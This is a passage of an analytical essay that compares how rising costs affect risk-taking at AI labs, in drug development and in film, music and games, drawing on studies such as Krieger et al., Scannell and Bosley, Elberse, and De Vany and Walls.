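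The amount of exploration can also change while its share of projects stays fixed. According to Harvard Business Review's *Is It Real?*, major innovations fell from 20.4% of companies' development portfolios in 1990 to 11.5% in 2004, while the number of growth projects rose. If the total number of projects grew by more than 77%, companies were working on more major innovations in 2004 than in 1990, despite their smaller share.

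The rule would at least set a minimum for a frontier lab. A tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about $500 million, roughly what the company spent on all its final training runs that year. That would have paid for 16 tests at $30 million each, which is a sizable program of experiments, but not for many attempts to use the results in a flagship model.

### Why Jerry Tworek left OpenAI

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on the research that led to o1, the company's first reasoning model. He announced his departure on January 5, 2026. In the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he said that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk research as OpenAI became more conservative, and that the large AI companies in general had become conservative.

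The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes several reasons Tworek gave. Competition to have the best model is so fierce that companies must constantly look strong to keep users and justify their spending on chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to do research that spans several teams. Pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs, so they look for quick successes. Product measures such as user growth take priority over fundamental research.

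Most of these pressures would exist even if training were cheap, since a company could still divide its researchers into rigid teams or judge them by user growth. In Tworek's account, cost matters mainly because companies have to justify their total spending on chips with a steady flow of good results. This pressure differs from the fear of wasting money on one failed run, so cheaper final runs wouldn't relieve it much if the company bought just as many chips.

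Pay should discourage risk mostly when it depends on staying, as it does when an employee would forfeit shares by leaving too soon. High pay alone is a less convincing explanation, because losing a well-paid job is a serious threat only if the next job pays much less, and a leading AI researcher can often find another well-paid one. Tworek suggested that he had plenty of opportunities. OpenAI has reportedly removed a holding period for new employees' shares, which The Decoder notes might encourage them to take risks. This fits the part of Manso's contract that tolerates early failure, because such a failure now costs the employee less. The other part, a reward for long-term success, is harder to provide in a large company, where even an excellent idea from one researcher may hardly change the value of the shares.

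OpenAI's decision in 2025 to concentrate on the chatbot and shelve side projects is consistent with what Tworek said about products. But he did some of the most influential exploratory research of the period at OpenAI after training had already become expensive, which is evidence against the idea that exploration simply declined as costs rose. He wants to work on new architectures and on models that keep learning while people use them, so he may notice a lack of support for those subjects more than support for others. His praise for Anthropic's focus and execution with less compute and a smaller team has little to do with exploration.

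### Anthropic's share offering and its founders' control

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. If it resembled the companies in Bernstein's study, its research would become more conventional afterward. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes unusual protection for managers from shareholders. The seven co-founders would hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, would elect a majority of the board. Outside investors who disliked a risky project could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote out the people who had approved it.

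Bernstein measured managers' protection from market pressure by whether the chief executive also chaired the board. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is chairperson, so the company would count as exposed, although both are co-founders and share control of the deciding vote. The reason novelty fell less in companies with protected managers should apply even more strongly to Anthropic.

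The founders' special share doesn't protect everyone who makes research decisions, such as a team leader who worries about promotion. The founders' control also doesn't stop inventors from leaving after they become rich when the shares start trading, one of the problems that Bernstein identified. And founders who can't easily lose their jobs are free to avoid risks as well as take them.

Anthropic's leaders present the arrangement as a way to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That promise concerns the company's goals and gives little indication of how much research risk its leaders will accept. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's central plan is to have its AI improve the next generation of AI, and the filing states that Anthropic will lose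 to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Whereas Tworek thinks competition pushes labs toward similar, safe work, Anthropic's leaders treat it as a reason to pursue an extremely ambitious goal, though they may do so with a familiar architecture.

Anthropic has enough money that fear of one expensive failure is unlikely to be its main constraint. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A final training run that cost $500 million and produced nothing would use up less than 0.5% of the remaining money.

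Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are a more serious source of pressure. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about six times the company's cash and almost 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, so the company may be able to pay easily. But to do so it has to keep selling models people want, and the founders' control of the shareholder vote doesn't release them from those contracts.

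## What happened in drug development as trials became more expensive

Drug companies have been deciding which ideas to put through an expensive final test for much longer than AI labs have. American law also requires them to register clinical trials, so economists can count failed projects as well as successful ones, which nobody can do for AI architectures.

### From compound to approved drug

A company tests many compounds on proteins, cells and animals, then tries the most promising ones on people. Phase 1 trials, which usually involve up to about 100 healthy volunteers, mainly test whether people can tolerate the drug. Phase 2 trials provide early evidence of whether it works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials test whether those results hold in up to several thousand patients and can last four years. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides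 whether the company may sell the drug.

Only about 10% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, and failures account for about 75% of development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new testing methods. Each stage costs more per candidate than the one before, so a company wants to discover failures early.

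Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug differ widely. The best-known one, by DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University, is $2.6 billion per approved drug. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) notes that this was 145% more than the 2003 Tufts estimate, after adjusting for inflation. LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug* used public data and found a median of $985 million and an average of $1.3 billion. It points out that most earlier estimates relied on confidential data that drug companies had given to researchers with financial ties to the industry. But the public data covered only 63 products, compared with 106 in the Tufts study, and included fewer from large companies, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

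Both estimates include spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. At the 10.5% annual rate used in both, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

These figures measure the cost per approved drug, which can rise even if companies spend no more on each candidate. Suppose a company spends an average of $100 million per candidate. If one in ten succeeds, each approved drug costs $1 billion. If the company moves to harder diseases, where one in 20 succeeds, each approved drug costs $2 billion. Rising costs can discourage companies from taking risks, but the cost per drug can also rise because companies are taking more of them.

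### Fewer drugs for each dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, who analyzed drug companies for investors, and his colleagues described this trend in 2012 and named it Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backward, a reference to Moore's law, the rule that computer chips improve exponentially. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total decline at roughly a hundredfold.

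The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarizes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to compete with a growing back catalogue of good, mostly cheap older drugs, which pushes companies toward harder diseases.
- The "cautious regulator" problem: after each drug scandal, regulators tighten their requirements, and they rarely loosen them again.
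- The "throw money at it" tendency: companies responded to problems by adding staff and spending, because returns had historically been good.
- The "basic research–brute force" bias: companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's chances in people.

The only caution among these causes is regulators' caution about patient safety, not companies' fear of losing an expensive trial. Competition from older drugs encourages companies to take risks, and a tendency to spend heavily on problems is hard to reconcile with a fear of spending.

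The decline stopped around 2010, which Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, describe as an apparent turning point. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat". Financial returns were unusually high from at least the 1960s until about 2000, then declined, and in recent years were probably lower than investors require. Scannell thinks they may have risen slightly in the last year or two, mainly because of GLP-1s, the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

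### What companies did with extra cash

Krieger and colleagues looked for caution in the molecules that companies chose to develop. They broke each molecule into chemical fragments and compared it with every earlier candidate that had reached phase 1. The similarity of two molecules, A and B, is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

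If two molecules have ten fragments each and share eight, they have 12 distinct fragments between them and a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. A candidate counts as novel if its similarity to its closest predecessor is low. Mevacor, the first approved statin (a type of cholesterol drug), scored 0.25 against its closest predecessor. Zocor, approved four years later, scored 0.82 because it closely resembles Mevacor. This score can be calculated before anyone knows whether the drug works, unlike a count of successful or highly cited drugs.

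Novel drug candidates were riskier but worth more on average. In these data, 18% of all candidates won approval, and a candidate one standard deviation more novel than another was 4.4 percentage points less likely to be approved, a reduction of about 24%. Drug companies patent candidates early, so the stock market's reaction to a patent reflects the chance of failure as well as the possible profit. By this measure, patents on the more novel candidate were worth about 10% more. A company that turned down such candidates was accepting lower average profit in exchange for less risk.

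Most of the novel drugs' extra failures happened before phase 3, the most expensive stage. Among candidates that reached phase 3, Krieger and colleagues found no significant difference in approval rates between novel and derivative drugs. An AI lab may not discover a new architecture's weaknesses until the most expensive stage of development, as happened with MiniMax's hybrid attention.

Krieger and colleagues used Medicare Part D to test whether money affected these choices. This 2003 American law extended older people's public insurance to cover more prescription drugs, which made existing drugs for older people more profitable, especially those with years of patent protection left. Suppose two companies each sell one drug that gets 75% of its revenue from older people and another that gets 50%. The first company's patent on the 75% drug has many years left, while its patent on the 50%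 drug will soon expire. The second company has the longer patent on the 50% drug instead. The first company gains more from the law, although the two otherwise have similar products and opportunities.

Companies that gained more from the law started more new projects. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to it led to 11% more new drug candidates. Most of the additional candidates were fairly novel, with no detected increase in near-copies of earlier drugs. Companies also developed more drugs for children, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only responding to greater demand from older patients.

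Among listed companies, only those that had little cash before the law passed responded, while those with large reserves didn't. Krieger and colleagues argue that even the companies with little cash could have paid for novel projects earlier, but feared that a failure would later force them to raise money on bad terms. On this account, a company's risk aversion depends on how much a project costs relative to what the company can afford to lose. The study didn't vary the price of trials, but a price that rose faster than a company's reserves should have much the same effect as a loss of cash.

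The same study found that large companies were bolder than small ones. About 55% of the drug candidates from companies with more than 20 approved drugs were novel, compared with 47% from companies with no approved drugs, which are the nearest counterpart to AI research startups. Krieger and colleagues attribute the difference to large companies' greater ability to survive a setback.

One limit of these results is that chemical structure is an imperfect guide to what a drug does. Crestor and Lipitor, for example, have different structures, but doctors often prescribe them interchangeably. The measure also leaves out biologics, which are drugs made from proteins, cells or tissues, although the researchers found similar results with other measures that include them. They also report a steady rise in the share of near-copies in development. This isn't necessarily a sign of growing caution, because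 each new molecule has more predecessors than the last, so its closest match should become more similar over time even if chemists work exactly as before.

### A shift toward riskier diseases

If expensive trials had made the industry cautious, companies should have moved toward diseases where drugs usually succeed. They did the opposite. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), by Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, examined projects on more than 28,000 compounds and found that investment had become more concentrated in areas with a high risk of failure. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, gives the figures by disease area, including these:

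| Disease area | Share of projects, 1990–1999 | Share of projects, 2000–2007 | Success rate | Average yearly sales of a drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and immune system | 21.8% | 29.8% | 1.8% | $105 million |
| Nervous system | 14.5% | 15.6% | 2.9% | $44 million |
| Infections | 18.9% | 18.4% | 3.9% | $82 million |
| Heart and circulation | 10.7% | 6.2% | 4.9% | $46 million |
| Urinary system and sex hormones | 4.0% | 2.9% | 11.8% | $21 million |

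The larger market for cancer and immune drugs doesn't fully explain the shift. Multiplying the success rate by average sales gives about $1.9 million a year for each cancer or immune project and $2.2 million for each heart project. On these historical averages, companies accepted a much greater chance of failure without higher expected sales. They may have thought future cancer drugs would sell for more, or found that cheap older heart drugs left little demand for new ones.

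Riccaboni calculates that the projects started in an average year between 2000 and 2004 would produce less than half as many drugs as those started in an average year of the 1990s, and attributes the decline to the changing mix of projects. Shifts among broad disease areas explain only a little of the decline. If each of the 11 areas in Riccaboni's data had kept a constant success rate, these shifts would have lowered the overall rate only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A finer breakdown could explain more, since an area as broad as cancer includes both easier and harder targets. The evidence that companies moved toward riskier projects is therefore stronger than the evidence that this move caused the decline in productivity.

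*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 50,000 projects up to 2017 and found that, after 2010, drug development concentrated further in areas with high uncertainty and high potential rewards, especially cancer. Failure rates nevertheless fell at every stage, though not significantly in phase 3, and remained higher than in the 1990s. Successful projects also relied increasingly on new mechanisms of action, the biochemical processes through which drugs work. The study scored novelty by how often a mechanism had appeared before, giving about 1 to a mechanism no earlier project had used and about 0.1 to one with nine earlier appearances.

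These findings are compatible with those of Krieger and colleagues, because a company can work in an area where most projects fail but still use a conventional molecule, such as a slightly modified version of an existing cancer drug. Taking more risk also does not necessarily widen the range of research. If every company moves into cancer, each accepts a higher chance of failure, but the industry may explore fewer diseases.

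### Research that takes too long

Some drug research is unattractive to companies because the results take a long time to arrive. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer. Cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take many years when patients typically survive for many years anyway. A company funded a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that hadn't spread.

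The same pattern appears across trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. Only about 6,000 enrolled patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had returned, and about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues found that longer survival wasn't associated with less research in cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. This suggests that companies did less research on early cancers more because results took a long time than because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating them. Publicly funded trials were also skewed toward quick results, but less strongly than private ones. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer depended on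 surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues could not determine how much of the private bias came from impatience and how much from patents. A patent usually lasts 20 years, and drug companies apply for it long before they can sell the drug. If an 18-year trial started on the day of the application, the company would have at most two years of protected sales, compared with at most 17 for a three-year trial. Long trials also tend to cost more, so the researchers couldn't cleanly separate the effect of waiting from the effect of cost.

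For an AI lab, the equivalent of a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that predicts how a full-sized model will perform. Such a measurement could make long projects more attractive even if final runs stayed just as expensive. But it would have to predict that performance reliably, and MiniMax couldn't be sure that its proxy metrics did.

### Better tests and more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suggest that declining predictive validity explains much of Eroom's law. In their model, every drug candidate has a test score, Y, and a true quality, R, which the company learns only at the end. Both follow the familiar bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, the test is useless. The company continues with candidates whose scores exceed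 a threshold y, and a candidate is good if its true quality exceeds another threshold, r. The share of selected candidates that are good is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

A company that screens more candidates can set a higher threshold for passing the test and still have some left. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation between test results and clinical outcomes (ρ) by 0.1 did more to increase the share of passing candidates that work in patients than screening ten times as many candidates.

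A simpler version of the model shows why. Suppose a company screens n candidates and develops only the one with the best score. On average, that candidate's true quality is ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best score averages 3.24 among 1,000 candidates and 3.85 among 10,000, because extreme scores are rare. Screening ten times as many candidates therefore raises the expected quality of the chosen candidate by only 19%, slightly less than the 20% gained by raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6.

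| Original correlation | Quality with 1,000 candidates | Quality with 10,000 candidates | Quality with 1,000 candidates and a correlation 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 2.92 |

When a test is poor, improving it slightly helps far more than screening ten times as many candidates. With a test whose correlation is 0.2, the company would have to screen a million candidates to do as well as it could by screening 1,000 with a test whose correlation is 0.3. When the test is already very good, screening more candidates is the better choice.

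Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A company using a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with quality has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests that have a 0.7 correlation with quality and with each other, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. The single test also selects a higher share of good candidates. Similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, and each additional test rejects more good candidates.

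Scannell and Bosley propose that good tests tend to become redundant. A test that predicts well leads to effective drugs, which leave less reason to keep working on that disease. Researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. Productivity could therefore fall even if companies stayed as willing to take risks and their equipment kept improving. This hypothesis is difficult to check because companies rarely know how closely an early test correlates with the final result.

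Scannell and Bosley confine their model's numerical results to the early stages of drug research, where good candidates are rare and companies reject most of what they screen. An AI lab choosing among architectures has a much shorter list. The best of ten candidates scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 100 scores 2.51, so testing 100 instead of ten improves the result by 63%. To gain as much from a better test, a lab would have to raise the test's correlation from 0.5 to about 0.81. The rule that a small gain in validity beats ten times as many candidates therefore applies better to the thousands of ideas that AI agents might produce than to a choice among ten architectures. A lab making that smaller choice is at a serious disadvantage if it can afford only a few large tests.

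### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug companies and AI labs both begin with cheap, imperfect tests and end with an expensive trial or training run. But a phase 3 trial tests one fixed compound, and if the compound doesn't work, the company usually has nothing to sell. An AI lab can pause and repair its final run, and even a disappointing model may become useful after more post-training. On the other hand, a drug company can develop 20 compounds as separate products, and the failure of one doesn't spoil the others. If a lab puts several new ideas into one flagship model, a single bad idea can cancel the benefit of the good ones. The lab therefore has more reason to be cautious about changes to that model's training run than a drug company with the same budget has about a new molecule.

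Patents make exploration more rewarding for drug companies than for AI labs. They give the inventor of a successful drug years of protection from copies, while AI labs rely more on secrecy. Even with patents, rivals benefit from a company's exploration. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. Failures can be useful too. Riccaboni reports that later patents cite patents on failed drugs almost as much as those on successful ones. If AI labs keep their failures secret, the field loses some of this benefit, and labs may spend money repeating one another's mistakes.

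Secrecy should make it easier for AI labs than for drug companies to profit from tests that predict well, which gives the labs a stronger reason to pay for them. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their laboratory models were poor but saw little profit in improving them. Once a company publishes early trial results, rivals can see which biological target it has chosen and pursue the same one without paying for a better laboratory model. An AI lab can release a language model without revealing which small tests led to its design.

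Stricter safety requirements caused part of the increase in drug costs, but an AI lab doesn't need a regulator's permission to try a new architecture. The "better than the Beatles" problem has a parallel in AI, because a new architecture has to beat a transformer that researchers have been improving since 2017. The parallel is limited, though, because customers keep paying for better AI models, while good older drugs stay on sale cheaply for decades.

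Drug companies also wait much longer than AI labs to find out whether a choice was right. According to Riccaboni, the average time from a drug's patent to its launch rose from 9.7 years in the 1990s to 13.9 years after 2000. MiniMax, by contrast, released a model with lightning attention and returned to full attention within the same year. AI labs can therefore correct an overly cautious choice sooner. But when rivals release new models every few months, even a two-year project is slow, and labs may neglect it just as drug companies have neglected long cancer trials.

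## What film, music and games show about large and small bets

A film studio has to finish a film and pay for the advertising before it knows whether anyone wants to see it, whereas a drug company finds out whether a drug works before it can sell it. The most influential account of the film business recommends that studios respond to this uncertainty by concentrating their money on a few expensive films rather than spreading it over many cheap ones.

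### The blockbuster strategy

Anita Elberse, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in her 2013 book *Blockbusters* that entertainment companies do best when they bet heavily on a few likely hits and spend much less on everything else. Her main example is Warner Bros., where Alan Horn became president in 1999. According to the book's prologue, "Show Business" (Macmillan), Horn began giving a disproportionate share of the production and marketing money to four or five "event films" out of about 25 films a year. A ticket costs the same whether the film cost $15 million or $150 million, so the extra spending could pay off only by attracting more people, which Horn expected stars and special effects to do. Warner Bros. became the first studio to earn more than $1 billion at the domestic box office for 11 years in a row.

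Elberse found that over one five-year period, the most expensive tenth of Warner's films took about a third of the production budget and brought in nearly half of the revenue. Each production dollar spent on them therefore earned almost twice as much as one spent on the other films. Big films also cost less to advertise relative to their production budgets. Harvard Magazine's *Anita Elberse on the big business of blockbusters* (2014) reports that Warner's top three films of 2010 used a third of the production budget but only 22% of the $700 million advertising budget. Publishers Weekly's *Blockbusters* adds that four of the studio's 22 films that year made 70% of its profits.

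These figures don't show what would happen if a studio spent more on an ordinary film. Studios give the largest budgets to projects that already look promising. The Harry Potter books, for example, had millions of readers before Warner filmed them. Some of the high return on expensive films must come from the choice of project rather than the size of the budget.

Elberse contrasts Warner with the television network NBC, which began "managing for margins" in 2007 under Jeff Zucker. NBC bought cheaper formats, avoided expensive actors and producers, and made fewer pilots, the trial episodes that networks use to judge a new series. By 2010 it had fallen from first place in the ratings to fourth, and Zucker was on his way out. But NBC had spent less on each program and also tested fewer of them, so its decline is weak evidence on whether a company should make many small bets instead of a few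 large ones. Pilots were also generally poor tests of demand, and one could cost several times as much as a regular episode.

### Concentration and familiarity

The blockbuster strategy combines two choices that a company can make separately. One is how many projects to divide the money among, and the other is how closely those projects should resemble earlier successes. All four combinations exist in film and in AI:

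| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| **A few large projects** | A Harry Potter film; the usual transformer with ten times the compute | *Gravity*; MiniMax's first flagship with lightning attention |
| **Many small projects** | Low-budget horror sequels; comparisons of data mixtures | *El Mariachi*; small tests of untried architectures |

Elberse often treats betting big and betting on something familiar as one choice. In Harvard Gazette's *The case for blockbusters* (2013), she says that making one huge bet is the safest approach, and that studios are "buying security" by using well-known stars or copying past successes. If the security comes from the copying, a huge bet on an original idea might not be safe.

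Familiar projects can also pay for new ones. In The Credits' *Harvard Professor Anita Elberse on Hollywood's Smart Bet on Blockbusters*, Elberse said that Warner could not have risked $100 million on *Gravity*, which took years to make, without the income from Harry Potter. The argument is plausible, though nobody can check what Warner would have done without that income. It also applies to a lab that funds its research with revenue from its chatbot.

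### Why the average film tells a studio so little

*Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) examined 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. The average film took in $17 million in the United States and Canada, in early-1980s dollars, which were worth about three times as much as today's. The median film took in $6.9 million. A few big hits raised the average so much that 71% of films fell below it.

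Among films that earned at least $40 million, the share that earned more than x million dollars was about

(40/x)^1.91

Each time the revenue threshold doubles, about 27% of the films remain. Of 100 films that reach $40 million, about 27 reach $80 million, seven reach $160 million and two reach $320 million. If film revenues followed a bell curve, the number of films would fall much faster at each step, and a huge hit would be almost impossible.

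With an exponent below 2, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is infinite in theory. In practice, the measured spread keeps growing as more films come out, because eventually one is bigger than any before it. De Vany and Walls conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision". However, the estimate of 1.91 comes from roughly 160 films above $40 million, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the true exponent could be above 2. The evidence for infinite variance is stronger for profits above $10 million, where the exponent is 1.36. At that value, the average profit is $38 million, the median is about $17 million, and the top tenth of these films earn more than half of the total.

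It is hard to judge a manager's skill from a few large bets. In a hypothetical studio, each film costs $10 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of earning $300 million. The rest earn $3 million, so the average profit is $7.9 million per film. If the studio makes ten films, it has a 60% chance of having no hits, which would lose it $70 million and make the business look hopeless. With exactly one hit, it would make $22.7 million per film and its managers would look brilliant. Neither result is close to the true average, and equally skilled managers could get either one.

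An average can mislead even in a sample of 2,015 films. The average film took in $1.86 at the box office for each dollar of its budget, but that figure drops to $1.51 without two tiny productions, *The Brothers McMullen* and *El Mariachi*, which took in 417 and 292 times their budgets. Dividing total revenue by total budgets, which gives expensive films more weight, yields $1.44. *The Brothers McMullen* made a profit of only about $3 million, so a large studio would need a great many such films to sustain itself.

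### What stars and sequels change

Studios hire stars partly to make success more predictable. In De Vany and Walls's data, the median film with a star took in $32.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for the median film without one. Star films also had much larger budgets, and perhaps better scripts. The median star film took in $1.36 per dollar of budget. Since a studio keeps only about half of ticket sales, it needs about $2 per dollar of budget to break even, so the typical star film lost money in theaters, before any income from video or foreign markets.

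With budget, genre and other factors held constant, a star raised a film's chance of earning at least $50 million by about 13 percentage points. That effect is large enough that "zero precision" understates what a studio can know. But when De Vany and Walls looked at stars individually, only 19 had a statistically significant association with hits. Causation could also run the other way, since an actor who happens to appear in a hit becomes a star and gets offered better projects.

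Sequels performed better than stars by some measures. This table compares box-office revenue per dollar of budget:

| | All films | Sequels |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of films earned less than | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Median | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| A quarter of films earned more than | 1.78 | 2.41 |
| Average | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Standard deviation | 11.81 | 1.74 |

The two tiny productions account for most of the difference in standard deviation that makes sequels look far less risky in the last two rows. Without them, sequels have a clearly higher average return instead of the same one. The middle half of sequels is spread about as widely as the middle half of all films. Sequels mainly offered a better result across most of the range, in exchange for giving up the chance of a return in the hundreds. Lower risk at the same average return is the classic reason for a cautious company to choose sequels, but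 a studio that cared only about average profit might well have chosen them too.

Part of sequels' advantage comes from selection, because studios seldom make a sequel to a failure. The advantage also fades during a film's run. Sequels opened on about 640 more screens than comparable films, but by the tenth week the difference had shrunk to about 200 and was no longer statistically significant. A familiar title helps get a film into theaters, and after that the audience's opinion matters more. Later sequels can also be less profitable. De Vany and Walls note that successive Batman films cost more and earned less.

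### Whether rising budgets made Hollywood cautious

Follows, who analyzes film industry data, counted 60 Hollywood films with budgets above $100 million in the decade to 2004 and 197 in the next decade. Familiar properties came to dominate the highest-grossing films over roughly the same period. Three of the top ten in North America in 1999 were sequels or prequels. In 2019 six were, and the other four were remakes or came from comic books. These lists depend on what audiences chose as well as what studios made, so they are only a rough guide to the studios' choices.

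Follows thinks the two trends are connected because larger budgets have put executives under pressure to avoid flops, and steadily producing mediocre films is better business than making a series of ambitious ones, some of which will lose a fortune. The hypothesis about AI labs is very similar.

Rose (2014), in *Why blockbusters are not the wave of the future*, offers another explanation: incomes rose and new theaters opened in countries where most people don't speak English. Action scenes translate better than jokes, and a character people already know needs less introduction. The growth of those markets would have encouraged studios to spend more and make familiar films even if executives had become no more afraid of failure. Times Higher Education's *Blockbusters* also gives reasons to doubt that the major companies bear as much risk as they appear to. They belong to diversified conglomerates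 and don't always pay the production costs of the films they distribute.

Familiar titles have not protected studios from large losses. S&P Global (2026) estimates that Paramount's eight films of 2025 will lose a combined $85.5 million over their lifetimes. The two most expensive, the eighth *Mission: Impossible* film and a new version of *The Running Man*, together cost $495.5 million to make and took in $666.2 million worldwide, or $1.34 per dollar of production cost. S&P Global's averages for the whole slate imply that the other six took in about $2.30 per dollar.

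Warner Bros. had a much better year. Luminate's *How Warner Bros. Revitalized Its Film Slate, From ‘Sinners’ to ‘Weapons’* reports that *Superman* and *A Minecraft Movie*, both based on famous properties, brought in nearly half of the studio's domestic revenue. Another third came from three horror films, two of them original. Either studio's results could be used to praise or condemn the blockbuster strategy.

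### Recorded music, where costs fell

Digital recording and distribution made it far cheaper to release a song, but most of the additional releases found almost no audience. According to The New Republic's *Why Blockbusters Will Always Rule Hollywood*, of the eight million tracks that sold at least one copy in North America in 2011, 95% sold fewer than 100 copies and about a third sold exactly one. Elberse takes such figures as evidence that digital technology favors blockbusters.

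Rose draws a different conclusion from the same market. The number of songs that sold more than a million copies rose steeply between 2007 and 2011, while the biggest hits got smaller. The top album of 2013 sold 2.4 million copies, the lowest total on record for a year's best seller. Part of this is because many buyers switched from albums to single tracks. But a market in which nearly every release fails can still produce more hits if it has many more releases.

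The number of new music recordings tripled between 2000 and 2008. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), by the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, estimates how much listeners gained from the additional releases. If record companies had always known which music people would like, they would already have released the best of it, and the extra recordings would have been ones they were right to reject, but if they often guessed wrong, some of them would be hits.

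The difference can be very large. Say there are 300 possible albums, ten of which would be hits, and the record industry can afford to release 100. With perfect foresight, it releases all ten hits, so if costs fall enough for it to release the other 200, it gains no more. If it can predict only six of the hits, the same fall in costs adds the other four.

Aguiar and Waldfogel built a statistical model of what listeners buy and which recordings are worth releasing. They forecast each recording's appeal from information available before its release and compared the forecasts with actual sales. They then calculated the benefit of tripling the number of recordings, once adding them in order of forecast appeal and once in order of actual appeal. The benefit was nearly 20 times as large in the forecast order, because some recordings with low forecasts turned out to be very popular.

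The figure of 20 compares two calculations and doesn't mean that listeners became 20 times better off. It also depends on how well the forecasts represent what record companies knew. An executive who has heard the songs may predict hits better than a statistical model. If so, fewer of the hits were real surprises and the ratio is too high. The general result is that when nobody can predict quality well, making each attempt cheaper leads to successes that experts would have turned down. Something similar happened in venture capital when cloud computing made startups cheaper to test.

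### Games, and the trouble with famous cases

Large video games now cost as much as the biggest films, or more. Activision told a California court in 2024 that *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* (2015) had cost more than $450 million over its lifetime and *Black Ops Cold War* (2020) more than $700 million. The first had sold about 43 million copies and the second about 30 million, so the cost per copy had more than doubled, though the first had been on sale for longer. Activision kept making games in the same series, as the caution hypothesis predicts, but a series that sells tens of millions of copies each time would be attractive at almost any budget.

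Sony made a large bet on *Concord*, an online shooting game that wasn't part of an existing series. Released in August 2024, it attracted so few players that Sony withdrew it after two weeks, refunded buyers and later closed the studio that made it. The following year, a small French studio, Sandfall Interactive, released its first game, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which its developers say cost less than $10 million. It sold millions of copies and won the industry's best-known game of the year award.

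Comparing well-known games like these two doesn't show that small studios innovate better than large ones, because it sets the best small bets against the worst large ones. Thousands of small games fail every year and hardly anyone can name them, but *Clair Obscur* became famous because it succeeded. *Concord*'s failure drew attention because the game cost so much, and a small game that failed as badly would have received none.

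Elberse's evidence for large bets has the same weakness. strategy+business' *Make Big Bets* calls it "mainly anecdotal", and some of the stories don't fit the thesis, according to The New Republic. She had rare access to executives such as Horn, but people study them because their bets paid off. The same caution applies to stories about AI startups that have just beaten larger rivals.

### What applies to AI

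The benefits of ideas in AI research may be as lopsided as the returns on films. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they measured to two changes. A lab can't learn much about the value of exploration from a handful of attempts if most of the benefit comes from a few ideas. If one new architecture in 20 is a major improvement, three attempts will all fail 86% of the time. So a lab might wrongly give up after three failures even if it isn't especially averse to risk.

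Labs can predict their results much better than studios can, at least when they use a familiar recipe. Harvard Magazine notes that nobody can test a new film in a laboratory the way one tests a dishwasher, because viewers disagree about what is good. A lab can estimate a model's loss before the final run and measure its performance on many tasks before release. Scaling a familiar recipe is therefore safer than making a film, even a sequel, so scaling should tempt labs more than sequels tempt studios, whatever a training run costs.

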